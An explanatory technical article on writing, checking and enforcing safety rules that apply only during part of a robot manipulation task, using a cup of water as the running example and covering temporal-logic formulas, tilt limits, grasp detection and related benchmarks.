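# Safety Constraints That Apply Only in Part of a Robot's Task: Writing, Checking and Enforcing Them in Learned Control Policies

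## What a phase-dependent safety constraint is

A phase-dependent safety constraint is a requirement on a robot that applies only while a stated condition holds. For example, a gripper must stay nearly level while it holds a full cup of water, but it may turn freely once it has put the cup down. In contrast, a rule such as "never strike a person" applies throughout every task.

Researchers use several names for such rules. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls them semantic constraints, because the rule depends on what an object is as well as where it is. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, uses the term procedural safety for keeping task order, preconditions and constraints intact over a whole run. Engineers who program each motion separately have a simple way to apply these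 rules, and most of the difficulty arises because neural networks that turn camera images directly into motion do not offer it.

### The cup of water

A robot arm moves a cup of water across a table. It reaches for the cup, closes its gripper, lifts the cup, carries it, sets it down and withdraws. From the lift to the set-down, the gripper must stay level, meaning that it holds the cup upright. If the gripper tips too far, the water spills.

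The rule is useless in the rest of the task and does some harm there. The arm may have to approach with the gripper pitched downward to clear a bottle in front of the cup, and turn the wrist to horizontal only at the last moment. As it withdraws, it may have to roll the wrist to avoid knocking over the cup it has just put down. Applying the rule throughout the task would forbid both movements, but omitting it would leave nothing to prevent a spill.

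Brunke and colleagues measured how much such a rule restricts movement. In their tests, people steered a seven-joint arm by remote control, through software that resists rotation when the gripper holds a cup of water but not when it holds a dry sponge. The gripper's median turning speed was about 75% lower with the rotation rule active. That restriction is reasonable to prevent spills but pointless while the gripper is empty, so their software drops the rule when the arm holds nothing.

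In some tasks, a rule can avoid phases by constraining the cup instead of the gripper. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 200 simulated household tasks, requires containers of liquid to stay upright at all times. This works in its tasks because the container starts upright and the robot only has to move it. If the robot has to pour the water out, or pick up an empty cup that lies on its side, the rule again needs a condition that depends on the phase, such as "while the cup is full, and until the pouring starts".

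### Trigger, requirement and end condition

The cup rule has three parts. The trigger, which starts the constrained phase when it becomes true, is that the gripper holds the cup clear of the table. The requirement, which must be true during that phase, is that the gripper stays within some limit of level. The end condition, which ends the phase, is that the cup stands on a surface again and the fingers have let go.

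An engineer can get any one of these wrong while the other two are right. If the trigger fires only once the cup is well above the table, the rule doesn't cover a tilt earlier in the lift. If the phase ends when the cup's edge first touches the table, the wrist is free to turn while the cup is still leaning.

The same structure appears in *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that checks simulated robot runs against rules about timing. Its grasp stability rule requires that whenever the robot grasps an object, the grasp must remain stable until the robot releases the object. The grasp is the trigger, stability is the requirement, and release is the end condition. The rule isn't specific to any object, so the same wording works for a cup, a bottle or a plate.

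### Why a learned policy contains no such rule

In robotics, a policy selects the robot's next action from its current observations. A learned policy, usually a neural network, learns to do this from recorded demonstrations or by trial and error. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the tray", and outputs robot motions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) also requires the network to generate the control commands itself, which excludes systems that only pick the next skill from a ready-made library.

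One early system of this kind, RT-1, learned from 130,000 recorded episodes covering 700 tasks. Its successor, RT-2, started from a network already trained on images and text from the internet, an approach that Kawaharazuka and colleagues describe as the standard design since then. The policies in Peng and colleagues' tests receive images of 256 by 256 pixels and produce eight numbers twenty times a second, seven for the arm's joints and one for the gripper. The network predicts a batch of future actions, the arm carries out the first eight, and the network then computes a new batch from fresh images.

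Most VLA policies learn by imitation. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) gives the usual formulation:

a(t) ~ π^θ(· | s(t)) ≈ ρ(· | s(t))

Here s(t) is the situation at time t, made up of the instruction and the current observation, and a(t) is the action. We write ρ for the distribution of actions that the demonstrators took in such situations, and π^θ for the distribution that the network produces with weights θ. Training adjusts θ until the two distributions roughly match. At run time the robot samples its action from π^θ.

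Nothing in that formula refers to tilt, cups or water. If every demonstrator kept the cup level, the policy will mostly keep it level too, at least in scenes like those in its training data. But the limit is then only a pattern spread across the network's weights, so an engineer cannot look it up and must retrain the policy to tighten it by five degrees. *Intervention-Robust VLA* concludes that even a well-trained VLA policy cannot guarantee safe execution.

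A VLA policy accepts text, so its instructions can include safety rules, but including them does not guarantee that the policy will follow them. Peng and colleagues trained some of their policies on instructions that end with the safety rules in plain English. The network receives these rules as one more input beside the images. They may shift the actions in the right direction, but no component checks the chosen action against the rules before the motors move.

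Engineers' remaining options are to train the constraint into the policy, check the policy's behaviour from outside, or change unsafe actions before they reach the motors. These can be combined, and people disagree about how far to rely on training. *VLSA* (2025), which proposes an external layer for "black-box" VLA policies, argues that training by trial and error usually treats safety as a penalty to trade against reward, so the robot's behaviour at run time still depends on what the network outputs. This argument favours the paper's own proposal, but Kim and colleagues, who have no external layer to promote, also list limited evidence for safety measures inside the policy among the gaps in the field.

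### How classical motion planning handles it

The older way of programming a robot makes the phases explicit. An engineer builds a task by calling a motion planner, software that searches for a collision-free path before the arm moves, once for each stretch of motion. PickNik's *Orientation-Constrained Planning*, a tutorial for its planning software MoveIt Pro, uses a glass of water as its motivating example and demonstrates the method on a robot that moves laboratory flasks to burners.

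The engineer opens the task's behaviour tree, a diagram of the steps that the program runs, and finds the planning step that needs the limit. In that step's orientation_constraint field, the engineer enters the part of the arm to constrain and the largest permitted angular error, in radians. The planner then searches only for paths that keep that part within this error of its starting orientation throughout the motion.

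The trigger is the start of the planned segment and the end condition is its finish, so neither has to be detected. The reach and the withdrawal are separate segments, and the engineer can leave their fields empty. To tighten the limit, the engineer edits one number.

PickNik also warns that the orientation at the goal must lie within the tolerance of the orientation at the start; otherwise the planner rejects the goal as invalid. A limit applied to the wrong phase can therefore keep the task from starting. For example, if the arm rests with its gripper pointing down and the engineer also applies the carrying limit to the approach, the planner cannot turn the gripper to grasp the cup from the side.

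The method measures tilt from the cup's starting orientation, so a cup that is tilted when the gripper closes on it will stay tilted, within tolerance, all the way across the table. This weakness carries over to learned policies. Brunke and colleagues make the same choice, using the gripper's orientation at pick-up as their reference. The alternative is to measure the cup's tilt from the vertical.

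A VLA policy has no segment to attach the field to. It outputs one stream of joint commands from the first reach to the withdrawal, and no line of code marks where carrying begins. Some recent designs, such as π0.5, generate a high-level step before the detailed motion. But the network also generates that step, so an engineer can't be sure that a label like "carry the cup" will appear at the moment the cup leaves the table.

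### Rollouts, predicates and temporal logic

Whoever checks or imposes the rule from outside therefore has to recover the phases from data, and has to state the rule exactly enough for a program to evaluate it. The raw material is the rollout: one complete run of a policy on a task, in simulation or on a physical robot, recorded step by step. A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about the robot and its surroundings at one instant, for example *held* (the gripper holds the cup) or *level* (the gripper is within its limit). Evaluate every predicate at every step and the rollout becomes a trace, a finite list of which statements were true when. A six-step trace of the cup task might look like this:

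| Step | What the arm does | *held* | *level* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | reaches, gripper pitched down | no | no |
| 1 | grasps the cup | yes | yes |
| 2 | lifts | yes | yes |
| 3 | carries | yes | yes |
| 4 | has released the cup on the table | no | yes |
| 5 | withdraws, wrist turned | no | no |

The rules are usually formulas of linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Pnueli's logic describes runs that never end, but robot recordings are finite, so Huang and colleagues and Peng and colleagues use LTLf, the variant for finite traces. LTLf adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written →). In the examples below, *placed* means the cup stands at its destination.

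| Operator | Meaning | Example from the cup task |
|---|---|---|
| always, G φ | φ is true at every step from now to the end | G(*held* → *level*): whenever the gripper holds the cup, it is level |
| eventually, F φ | φ is true now or at some later step | F *placed*: the cup reaches its destination at some point |
| next, X φ | φ is true at the following step | *held* ∧ X ¬*held*: the gripper holds the cup now and no longer holds it one step later |
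| until, φ U ψ | ψ becomes true at some step, and φ is true at every step before that | *level* U *placed*: the gripper stays level until the cup arrives, and the cup does arrive |
| weak until, φ W ψ | as for until, except that ψ may never come, in which case φ must be true to the end | *level* W *placed*: the gripper stays level until the cup arrives, or to the end of the recording |

Some authors write □ for G, ◇ for F and ○ for X.

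In the six-step trace, G *level*, the rule without its phase condition, is false because the gripper was pitched down at step 0 while it was still reaching. G(*held* → *level*) is true. An "if … then" statement is true wherever its "if" part is false, so steps 0, 4 and 5 pass whatever the wrist does. If *level* were "no" at step 3, the formula would be false, as it should be, even if the cup later arrived in the right place.

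G(*held* → *level*) needs no separate end condition, since the phase ends when *held* turns false. Other rules need one because their trigger ends long before the phase does. Huang and colleagues include a hygiene rule of this sort, which requires the robot to avoid clean items after touching raw food until it has been through a cleaning step. An "if … then" on the touch alone would apply only during the touch, which may last a second, though the prohibition may need to last several minutes. An "until" operator keeps the prohibition in force until the cleaning step is done.

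Strict and weak until differ only when the awaited event never happens. Suppose a rollout runs out of time with the cup still in the air, having stayed level throughout. The strict formula *level* U *placed* is false because the cup was never placed, while the weak formula *level* W *placed* is true because nothing unsafe happened. Strict until therefore requires task completion as well as safety.

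### Speed limits and ordering rules

A phase can govern more than orientation. For example, Brunke and colleagues say a robot should "be slower or more cautious when holding a knife". The trigger is a knife in the gripper, the requirement is a limit on behaviour, and the end condition is that the robot has put the knife down. Their system assigns caution to each pairing of the held object with a nearby object, so an arm holding a cup of water must take care around a laptop. It applies caution by lowering the limit on how fast the gripper may approach a forbidden region. In one demonstration with a cup of water, they set that limit to a quarter of its usual value.

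Ordering rules say that one thing must happen before another. In one group of Peng and colleagues' tasks the robot has to put a lid on a container before it transports it, and their formula reads

on(container, table) W on(lid, container)

that is, the container stays on the table until the lid is on it. The constrained phase here begins with the rollout, so the rule needs no trigger. A similar rule keeps a hinged jar on the table until the robot has closed it. Unlike a rule against spilling, these rules are broken the moment an open container leaves the table, even if not a drop comes out.

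Peng and colleagues deliberately chose weak until. Under strict until, a robot that never moved would violate the rule, because the lid would never go on. Weak until lets the motionless robot pass, which is correct for a safety rule but awkward when comparing policies by their scores. Their published task files write weak until as U, which elsewhere stands for strict until.

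## Choosing the limit and writing it as a formula

Before a program can check the cup rule, someone must replace "nearly level" with an angle and "while the gripper holds it" with a temporal logic operator. The angle follows from the shape of the cup and how the arm moves. The operator determines how the check handles edge cases, such as a recording that ends with the cup still in the air.

### How far the cup can tip

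Tilt is the angle between the cup's own upright axis and the vertical. Let u be an arrow of length 1 that points from the cup's base to its rim, and let u_z be the vertical component of that arrow. Then

tilt = arccos(u_z)

An upright cup has u_z = 1 and a tilt of 0°, and a cup on its side has u_z = 0 and a tilt of 90°. Spinning the cup about its own axis cannot spill anything, and it does not change u_z. Robot software often stores an orientation as a quaternion, which is four numbers (w, x, y, z). If the upright axis is the z-axis of the cup's model, then u_z = 1 − 2(x² + y²).

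Suppose a straight-sided cup 8 cm wide and 10 cm high holds water 8 cm deep. When the cup tips, the water surface stays horizontal, so the water rises along the lower wall by half the cup's width times the tangent of the tilt, or 4 cm × tan(tilt). The rim is 2 cm above the water when the cup is upright, so the water reaches the rim when tan(tilt) = 0.5, at about 26.6°.

That figure holds for a cup that stands still or moves at constant velocity. If the arm accelerates sideways at a steady rate a, the water rises against the trailing wall and its surface slopes by arctan(a/g), where g is 9.81 m/s². At 2 m/s² the slope is about 11.5°. A backward lean adds to this angle, which leaves about 15° for tilt. A forward lean would offset the slope, but a single limit has to cover the worst direction.

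| Depth of water | Tilt that spills it at rest | Tilt left at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cm | 45.0° | 33.5° |
| 7 cm | 36.9° | 25.3° |
| 8 cm | 26.6° | 15.0° |
| 9 cm | 14.0° | 2.5° |

The limit of 15° therefore assumes that the water is at most 8 cm deep and the acceleration is at most 2 m/s². One more centimetre of water would remove most of the allowed tilt. The calculation also ignores sloshing. When the arm starts abruptly, the water swings past its steady slope. In the simplest model, an oscillator without friction, it reaches twice that slope, about 23°, which would leave only about 3.5° for tilt, so 15° is a starting value that needs testing with a real cup.

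Peng and colleagues use the same figure in their simulated household tasks. They allow 15° for containers of liquid, 30° for jars and stacked objects, and 45° for dry objects on a cluttered table or near a cabinet. For liquids they also measure spillage directly, using a predicate *spilled* that becomes true when the container has lost more than 15% of its simulated liquid. This test detects water that a jolt throws out of an upright cup, but it misses smaller losses that can still leave a fair-sized puddle, and it responds only after the spill. The tilt limit gives earlier warning and also works on a physical robot that cannot measure lost water.

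*Beyond the End-Effector* (Huang, Seita and Bıyık, 2026) uses a wider limit. In one task, the robot lifts the handle of a coffee machine with its forearm or wrist while its gripper holds a cup of water, and the gripper may lean up to 25° from upright. With the example cup, that would leave 1.6° for acceleration, and an acceleration of less than 0.3 m/s² would use it up. With 7 cm of water instead of 8, the same limit would be safe up to about 2 m/s². A limit copied from another project is therefore of little use without the corresponding fill level and acceleration.

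### The gripper's axis or the cup's axis

The 25° limit applies to an axis of the gripper. In that robot's coordinates, the palm faces along the z-axis, the fingers close along the y-axis, and the x-axis runs across the palm. The x-axis is vertical when the gripper holds a cup from the side, and the y-axis is vertical when it holds a plate by the edge. The rule fails if it limits the wrong axis. A rule that only kept the z-axis horizontal would let the gripper roll about that axis and empty the cup.

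The arm's joint sensors give the gripper's axis at every control step, without a camera, but using that axis to measure the cup's tilt assumes that the cup stands straight between the fingers. If an upright gripper closes on a cup that leans 10° and then tilts 15° the same way, the cup ends up tilted by 25°. A cup that rotates in a loose grip causes the same error. The methods of PickNik and of Brunke and colleagues, which measure tilt from the orientation at pick-up, are also subject to it.

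Peng and colleagues instead measure the tilt of the object's own vertical axis. Spilling depends on this tilt, and a simulator supplies it exactly. On a physical robot, software has to estimate it from camera images in which the hand covers part of the cup, and an error of 5° is a third of a 15° limit.

A compromise is to record the cup's orientation relative to the gripper once, at the moment of the grasp, while the cup is still upright on a level table. The joint sensors are then enough to compute the cup's tilt. This corrects for a crooked grasp but not for later slipping, which needs a separate check. In the formulas that follow, *level* means that the cup's own tilt is at most 15°.

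### Three formulas on four recordings

The simplest formula is the implication from the previous section:

G(*held* → *level*)

The alternatives keep the requirement in force from the grasp until an explicit end condition. Let *released* mean that the cup stands on a surface and the fingers are clear of it. With strict until, the rule is

G(*held* → (*level* U *released*))

and with weak until it is

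G(*held* → (*level* W *released*))

The table shows the results for all three on four recordings of four steps each. In each recording, y means a predicate is true at that step and n means it is false.

| Recording | *held* | *level* | *released* | Implication | Strict until | Weak until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper never grasps the cup | n n n n | y y y y | y y y y | true | true | true |
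| The gripper holds the cup level until the recording stops | n y y y | y y y y | y n n n | true | false | true |
| The cup slips out of the gripper and tips over | n y y n | y y y n | y n n n | true | false | false |
| The cup tilts in the gripper, then stands upright on the table | n y y n | y y n y | y n n y | false | false | false |

The second recording is the unfinished carry from the previous section, and only strict until rejects it. A team that used strict until would therefore count slow robots as unsafe.

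The plain implication misses the fall in the third recording. At the last step the cup has fallen over, but the gripper no longer holds it, so the "if" part is false and the formula is true. Both until formulas are false for this recording because they require *level* from the grasp to the set-down, whether or not the gripper still holds the cup.

That result depends on the definition of *released*. If an engineer defines it as "the fingers no longer hold the cup", the weak-until formula becomes logically equivalent to the plain implication, and the third recording passes all three checks. The weak-until operator is useful only if the end condition distinguishes setting the cup down from losing hold of it.

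The first recording satisfies all three formulas only because the trigger never occurs in it. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and any rule of the form "if … then" can be satisfied this way. Whoever scores the recordings therefore has to count separately how often the trigger occurred.

### Scope patterns and ordering rules

Requirements that apply during only part of a run are much older than learned robot policies. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) examined 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, in areas including hardware protocols, avionics and databases, and matched 92% of them to a small set of patterns. Each pattern combines a requirement, such as "P is true throughout", with a scope, the stretch of the run in which the requirement applies. The scope can be the whole run, or the part before an event, after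 an event, between two events, or after one event until another.

The last two look almost the same in English, but their formulas differ. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, the online catalogue that accompanies the work, gives both. With the cup's predicates filled in, "between *held* and *released*" becomes

G((*held* ∧ ¬*released* ∧ F *released*) → (*level* U *released*))

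and "after *held* until *released*" becomes

G((*held* ∧ ¬*released*) → (*level* W *released*))

Both scopes include the step that starts the phase and exclude the step that ends it. Only the first formula contains the term F *released*, which restricts the rule to phases that eventually end. The "between" formula therefore accepts the third recording above, because the fallen cup never stands on a surface again. It would also accept a run in which the arm pours the water on the floor and runs out of time with the empty cup in its gripper. The "after … until" formula is the right choice for a safety requirement, and it is equivalent to the earlier weak-until rule because *held* and *released* are never true together.

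Some tools have no weak-until operator. The catalogue gives equivalents for that case, including

P W R = (G P) ∨ (P U R)

The same catalogue contains a pattern for order, "S precedes P", with the formula ¬P W S: P stays false until S has happened. Peng and colleagues' rules about lids and jars have this form. P is "the container is off the table", and S is "the lid is on". The complete rule for their 30 lid tasks is

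(on(container, table) W on(lid, container)) ∧ G ¬dropped(container)

and for their 26 jar tasks it is

(on(jar, table) W closed(jar)) ∧ G intact(jar)

where *intact* means that the object has not dropped and is upright.

The formulas rule out less than the English sentences suggest. Weak until imposes nothing after its awaited event has happened. If the lid goes on at step 50 and falls off at step 80 while the robot carries the container, the lid rule is still satisfied. To cover that case, the rule would need a phase condition, G(¬on(container, table) → on(lid, container)), which requires the lid to be on whenever the container is off the table. Also, *dropped* becomes true only near the floor, so a capped container that falls from the gripper back onto the table breaks neither part of the lid rule. A jar that falls this way does violate the jar rule if it ends up more than 30° from upright.

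Strict until would count a motionless robot as unsafe, but Peng and colleagues also have another reason for using weak until. Their monitors label every step as safe or as a violation, so each violation must happen at a definite step. When an open jar leaves the table, nothing the robot does afterwards can repair the run. The recording up to that step is a bad prefix, a beginning that no continuation can make acceptable. When a robot never closes the jar, no such step exists, because it could always close the jar one step later. Peng and colleagues therefore publish only rules for which every violation has a bad prefix. The letter U in their task files is harmless because strict and weak until have the same bad prefixes, and the monitor rejects a run only when it finds one.

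### From a readable rule to the formulas that run

Huang and colleagues give the rules of SafeManip in two versions, ten short templates for readers and the twenty formulas that their program evaluates. They warn that most of the templates would misfire on real recordings, in both directions, if a program applied them literally. Their worked example is the grasp stability rule:

G(*ObjGrasped* → (*StableGrasp* U *ObjReleased*))

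The template uses strict until, so a recording that ends while the robot is still correctly holding the object counts as a violation. The opposite error, missing a real violation, is worse. If an object slips out of a closing gripper and lands on the table, simple contact signals register a release, and the formula is satisfied. The simulator can also report for a single step that the fingers have lost contact with an object that never moved, which again looks like a release.

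Huang and colleagues replaced the template with two separate formulas. The first checks the hold itself:

G(*object_grasped* → ((*object_sync* U ¬*object_grasped_raw*) ∨ G *object_sync*))

*object_sync* means that the object moves rigidly with the gripper. The part after ∨ makes the until weak, so a recording that ends mid-hold can still satisfy the formula. The two versions of "grasped" come from the same contact signal. *object_grasped* changes only after the new reading has lasted five steps (a quarter of a second), so that flicker doesn't start a phase. The raw version changes at once, so the hold ends at the step when contact is lost.

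The second formula checks how the hold ended:

G(*object_dropped* → (*object_released* ∨ (¬*object_left_gripper* U *object_grasped*)))

Despite its name, *object_dropped* becomes true whenever a grasp ends, whether deliberately or accidentally. The formula then requires either that the gripper is opening or that the object already rests on something, as evidence that the robot meant to let go. The part after ∨ allows a brief loss of contact if the robot regains its grip before the gripper and object have separated.

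If the recording ends mid-hold, the first formula is satisfied and nothing triggers the second. A normal set-down satisfies both. If the object slips out and falls while the fingers are closing, the first formula may still be satisfied, because the object moved with the gripper until contact ended, but the second is violated. Huang and colleagues count violations of the two formulas separately, so their results distinguish accidental drops from unstable holds.

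The revised rule still has gaps. Because *object_dropped* includes the five-step delay, the check comes a quarter of a second after contact is lost, and an object can fall about 30 cm in that time. On a literal reading of the definitions, a cup that slips from a low height may already be resting on the table when the program checks for evidence of intent, so the slip would count as a release. The rule also doesn't limit tilt. If the gripper turns over while holding the cup firmly, *object_sync* remains true while the water runs out. A task with a full cup therefore also needs the tilt rule.

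Two other SafeManip rules needed revision because the recordings are finite. One template requires that a released object eventually settles. A program can confirm a violation of this rule only at the last step of the recording, so the working formula sets a deadline of 100 steps, or five seconds. The prohibition in the hygiene template ends with a cleaning step, but one of the two simulators has no cleaning action. Under strict until, every run there in which the robot touches raw food for long enough to trigger the rule would count as a violation. With weak until, the robot can obey the rule by touching nothing clean for the rest of the run.

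### A number instead of yes or no

All the formulas so far are either true or false. A carry with a maximum tilt of 14.9° and one with a maximum of 2° get the same result. Signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for numerical signals, can also give a margin, which is positive when a formula is satisfied and negative when it is violated. For *level*, the margin is 15° minus the tilt. The other operators have simple rules. "Not" changes the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "always" takes the smallest margin over time. Since "if A then B" means "not A, or B", the margin of an implication is

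margin(A → B) = max(−margin(A), margin(B))

Using this for G(*held* → *level*) also requires a margin for *held*. If the gripper counts as holding the cup when its fingers measure a force of at least 2 newtons, the margin is that force minus 2 newtons.

| Moment | Force | Tilt | Margin of *held* | Margin of *level* | Margin of *held* → *level* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm reaches for the cup | 0 N | 0° | −2 | 15 | 15 |
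| The arm carries the cup | 10 N | 12° | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| The grip loosens and the cup tips | 1 N | 40° | −1 | −25 | 1 |

The margin of the whole rule is the smallest value in the last column, +1, which counts as a pass. The 1 is in newtons, not degrees. The force was 1 N too low to count as a hold, and the cup was 25° past its limit at that moment.

Dividing each margin by its own limit avoids mixing units. Huang, Seita and Bıyık's planner does something similar to compare limits on angles with limits on positions. It computes the fraction of each allowance that the robot has used. But scaling does not reveal the spill. The loosened grip now has a margin of 0.5 and the normal carry has a margin of 0.2, so the rule still passes with an overall margin of 0.2.

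The result is easier to interpret if *held* is a plain yes or no, with a margin of +∞ when true and −∞ when false. The result is then 3°, the smallest gap between the tilt and its limit while the gripper held the cup. A run without any grasp gets an infinite margin, which makes vacuous satisfaction easy to spot. But only the weak-until formula covers the loosened grip, because it applies until the cup stands on a surface. Its margin is −25°, the true size of the violation.

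Any mistake in choosing the trigger or end condition therefore carries over to the numerical margin, and a positive margin can make the mistake harder to notice. Peng and colleagues mention STL monitors in their review of earlier work, but their own monitors label each step yes or no.

### Who writes the rule

In most of the work described so far, an engineer or researcher writes the formula by hand. SafeManip's revisions show that specialists' first versions can be wrong in ways that appear only on real recordings. Dwyer and colleagues saw the notation as a major obstacle. One of their examples requires that a lift arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of the doors there. Writing this in temporal logic takes five nested "until" operators. Short recordings like the four above are an easy way to test any formula, because an engineer can work out the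 right answer for each one in advance.

Engineers can also write fewer rules by attaching them to properties such as "fragile" or "raw", as Huang and colleagues do. A separate catalogue lists which of 60 properties apply to each of 262 kinds of objects and kitchen fixtures. Some entries come from the simulator's data and others from fixed common-sense rules. The team added the rest with the help of a language model and verified them against real settings. The language model therefore affects which objects a rule covers, but it does not help write the temporal formula.

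Huang, Seita and Bıyık give a language model a larger role. Their system calls GPT-5.5 twice before the arm moves. In the first call, the model receives a camera image and a task description and lists the relevant objects, which other software then locates in three dimensions. In the second call, the model receives only text giving the task, the objects' positions and the gripper's current pose. It replies with constraints of two fixed types: axis cones, which keep one axis of the gripper within a given angle of a given direction, and position regions, which keep the gripper inside a box or sphere. The prompt recommends a cone for objects that could spill or slide off, and a region when the gripper has to stay in a certain place, such as above a sink while holding a wet sponge. It also tells the model to use only one constraint unless the task needs two.

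The researchers checked 100 of these outputs, 20 for each of four tasks and 20 for a version of one task with two constraints. All 100 used the right type of constraint, and 94 were fully correct. The other six were too strict. Three placed the permitted region around the gripper's parked position instead of the point where a rope tied it down, and three placed a box above the height where the arm had to work. In these cases the planner finds no acceptable path and the robot doesn't move, so the task fails but nothing spills. None of the outputs were classed as "looser than deployed", the dangerous kind of error.

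This is encouraging, but the developers ran the test themselves, on five settings and with one version of the model. Even if the 100 outputs were independent samples, zero dangerous errors would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The scoring also allowed an output to count as fully correct with a cone up to twice as wide as the reference, if it accepted a successful recorded motion and rejected a set of deliberately bad poses. With a reference of 25°, a cone of 40° could pass, although the example cup spills at 26.6°. The second call, which sets the angle, gets no information about how full the cup is unless the task description mentions it.

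More importantly for phase-dependent rules, the model never has to write a trigger or an end condition. The gripper already holds the cup when planning starts, and the constraint applies to the whole planned motion, as with the field in PickNik's software. The audit therefore measures how well a language model chooses a limit, but not whether it would define *released* correctly.

Another approach, used in research that Peng and colleagues cite, is to infer rules from recorded demonstrations, including rules about timing. Nobody has to state the limit, but safe demonstrations show only what people did, which may differ from what the task allows. If the largest tilt in the recordings is 6°, a program may infer a limit of 6°, even though the cup could tilt to 15° without spilling. If the demonstrators used half-full cups, it may infer a limit of 30°, at which a full cup would spill. It may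 also be unclear when the limit applies. If every demonstrator also approaches the cup with a level gripper, the data fit "always level" and "level while holding the cup" equally well, and only a recording with a tilted approach could distinguish them.

Demonstrations can also contain mistakes. When Huang and colleagues ran their monitors on human demonstrations of successful tasks, 0.73% of the rule checks in one of the two simulators found a violation, and a human reviewer confirmed every one. If a demonstrator carelessly tilts an object too far even once, a program that sets its limit at the largest recorded tilt would permit tilting that far.

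## Detecting when the constrained phase begins and ends

The cup formulas all depend on the predicate *held*, which a program must evaluate at every step. In a simulator, the program can read an exact list of which bodies touch each other. On a physical robot, it has to infer a grasp from indirect measurements, such as the current in the gripper's motor. If *held* becomes true too late, the formula doesn't cover what happened to the cup before then.

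### What counts as held in a simulator

Huang and colleagues compute SafeManip's raw and delayed versions of *held* at 20 frames per simulated second. The raw signal is true when at least two finger bodies touch the object in the same frame and the finger joints have closed past a set value. Requiring two finger bodies rules out a single finger that brushes the cup or pushes it across the table. The joint requirement rules out an open gripper that touches both sides of the cup on its way in.

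Either condition can also reject a real hold. If the robot lifts the cup with one finger through the handle, *held* may stay false as the cup crosses the table. A very wide cup could stop the finger joints before they reach the set value. That value is 0.0399 in one of SafeManip's simulators and 0.02 in the other, and the two scales are unrelated, so an engineer has to find a new value for each gripper.

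The delayed signal's five-frame wait filters out brief touches and brief gaps in contact. Huang and colleagues based its length on recordings of whether objects were at rest, where noise lasted one or two frames and every real period of rest lasted at least seven. Any wait from three to seven frames would have separated noise from rest in those recordings, but noise in finger contact may last for a different number of frames.

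When the delayed signal ends, the program treats the release as deliberate if the gripper is opening in that frame or the one before, or if something already supports the object. It counts a brief loss of contact as a real separation only if a box around the object no longer overlaps a box around the gripper. If the robot opens its fingers slightly and catches the cup again, the boxes still overlap, so the program does not count this as letting go.

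SafeManip's *object_released* is too weak to serve as *released* in the cup rule, because a robot that opens its gripper in mid-air satisfies it. Its *object_settled* predicate is closer. The object must be supported by something suitable, move at less than 0.05 m/s and turn at less than 14° per second relative to that support, and be more than 1 cm from the gripper. A cup lying still on its side would pass, so the cup rule also needs an upright test.

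Other benchmarks define the same words differently. SafeManip counts a cup that slips from the gripper onto the table as a drop, but Peng and colleagues use *dropped* only for objects near the floor, so the two sets of drop counts are not comparable.

### A quarter of a second at the start

At 20 frames per second, five frames take 0.25 s. If the wrist starts turning at 60° per second as soon as the fingers close, it turns 60 × 0.25 = 15° before *held* becomes true, which uses up the whole allowance for the example cup. An arm lifting at 10 cm/s also raises the cup 2.5 cm in that time.

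A check on a recording usually finds the violation despite the delay, because a cup that is past 15° when the detected phase begins breaks the rule at that frame. The check misses only a tilt that exceeds the limit and returns within the delay. For example, the wrist would have to turn at 100° per second to tip the cup to 20° and bring it back to 15° in a quarter of a second. The delay is more serious for an action filter, which would start to act only when the cup had no tilt allowance left.

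Huang and colleagues varied seven of SafeManip's thresholds one at a time on human demonstrations, and varying six of them did not change any verdict. But SafeManip has no rule that limits a cup's tilt during a carry, so this result is only weak evidence about whether the cup rule can tolerate the delay.

With a complete recording, a program can remove the delay afterwards by moving the start of the phase back to the first frame of contact. *Spatially Prompted Visual Trajectory Prediction for Egocentric Manipulation* (2026) does something similar when it divides recordings into phases using the gripper's opening. It marks the start of each grasp just after the last sample in which the gripper was wide open. However, it starts the transport phase later, after an interval for the initial lift set at 5% of the recording. An engineer who used that transport label for the cup rule would leave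 half a second of a ten-second run unchecked, just as the cup leaves the table.

A delay at the end of the phase does less harm than one at the start, which can spill water that the robot cannot recover. If *held* stays true for 0.25 s after the fingers let go, the robot may have to keep its wrist level longer than necessary. If the arm has to roll its wrist to avoid knocking the cup over as it withdraws, it can wait that quarter of a second before moving.

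A late end is also easier to notice, because it can cause a false alarm that an engineer can investigate by watching the recording. If the detector misses the grasp completely, the rule never applies, so the run passes with no violation to review. A gap in detection in the middle of a carry is as dangerous as a late start, because it also leaves the rule off while the cup is full.

### Starting the phase earlier

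One remedy is to make the arm wait before lifting. In *Hybrid Roller-Jamming Gripper for Object Acquisition and Retention Under Pose Uncertainty* (2026), the control program detects a firm hold, applies a vacuum for two seconds to stiffen the gripper's rollers, and then lets the arm lift. A pause of 0.25 s would cover SafeManip's delay. But a learned policy won't necessarily pause there, so its developers would have to train it to pause or add a component that makes it pause.

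Another remedy is to keep both the raw and the delayed signal and combine them. The table shows the effect of each choice.

| *held* is true when | Real grasp | Two-frame touch | Two-frame gap during a carry | Real release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the raw signal is true | starts at once | false phase of two frames | rule off for two frames | ends at once |
| the delayed signal is true | starts 0.25 s late | no phase | rule stays on | ends 0.25 s late |
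| both are true | starts 0.25 s late | no phase | rule off for two frames | ends at once |
| either is true | starts at once | false phase of two frames | rule stays on | ends 0.25 s late |

SafeManip's rule about unstable holds works like the third row, starting with the delayed signal and ending with the raw one. This suits the rule because an object's motion is not evidence of how well it was gripped once the object has left the fingers. The fourth row is better for the cup because it applies the rule whenever there is doubt.

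How much a false phase matters depends on how the engineer measures tilt. If *level* refers to the cup's tilt, a brief touch does no harm, because the cup is still upright on the table. If the robot can't see the cup well enough and *level* refers to the gripper, a gripper pitched down to clear a bottle breaks the rule at the first touch.

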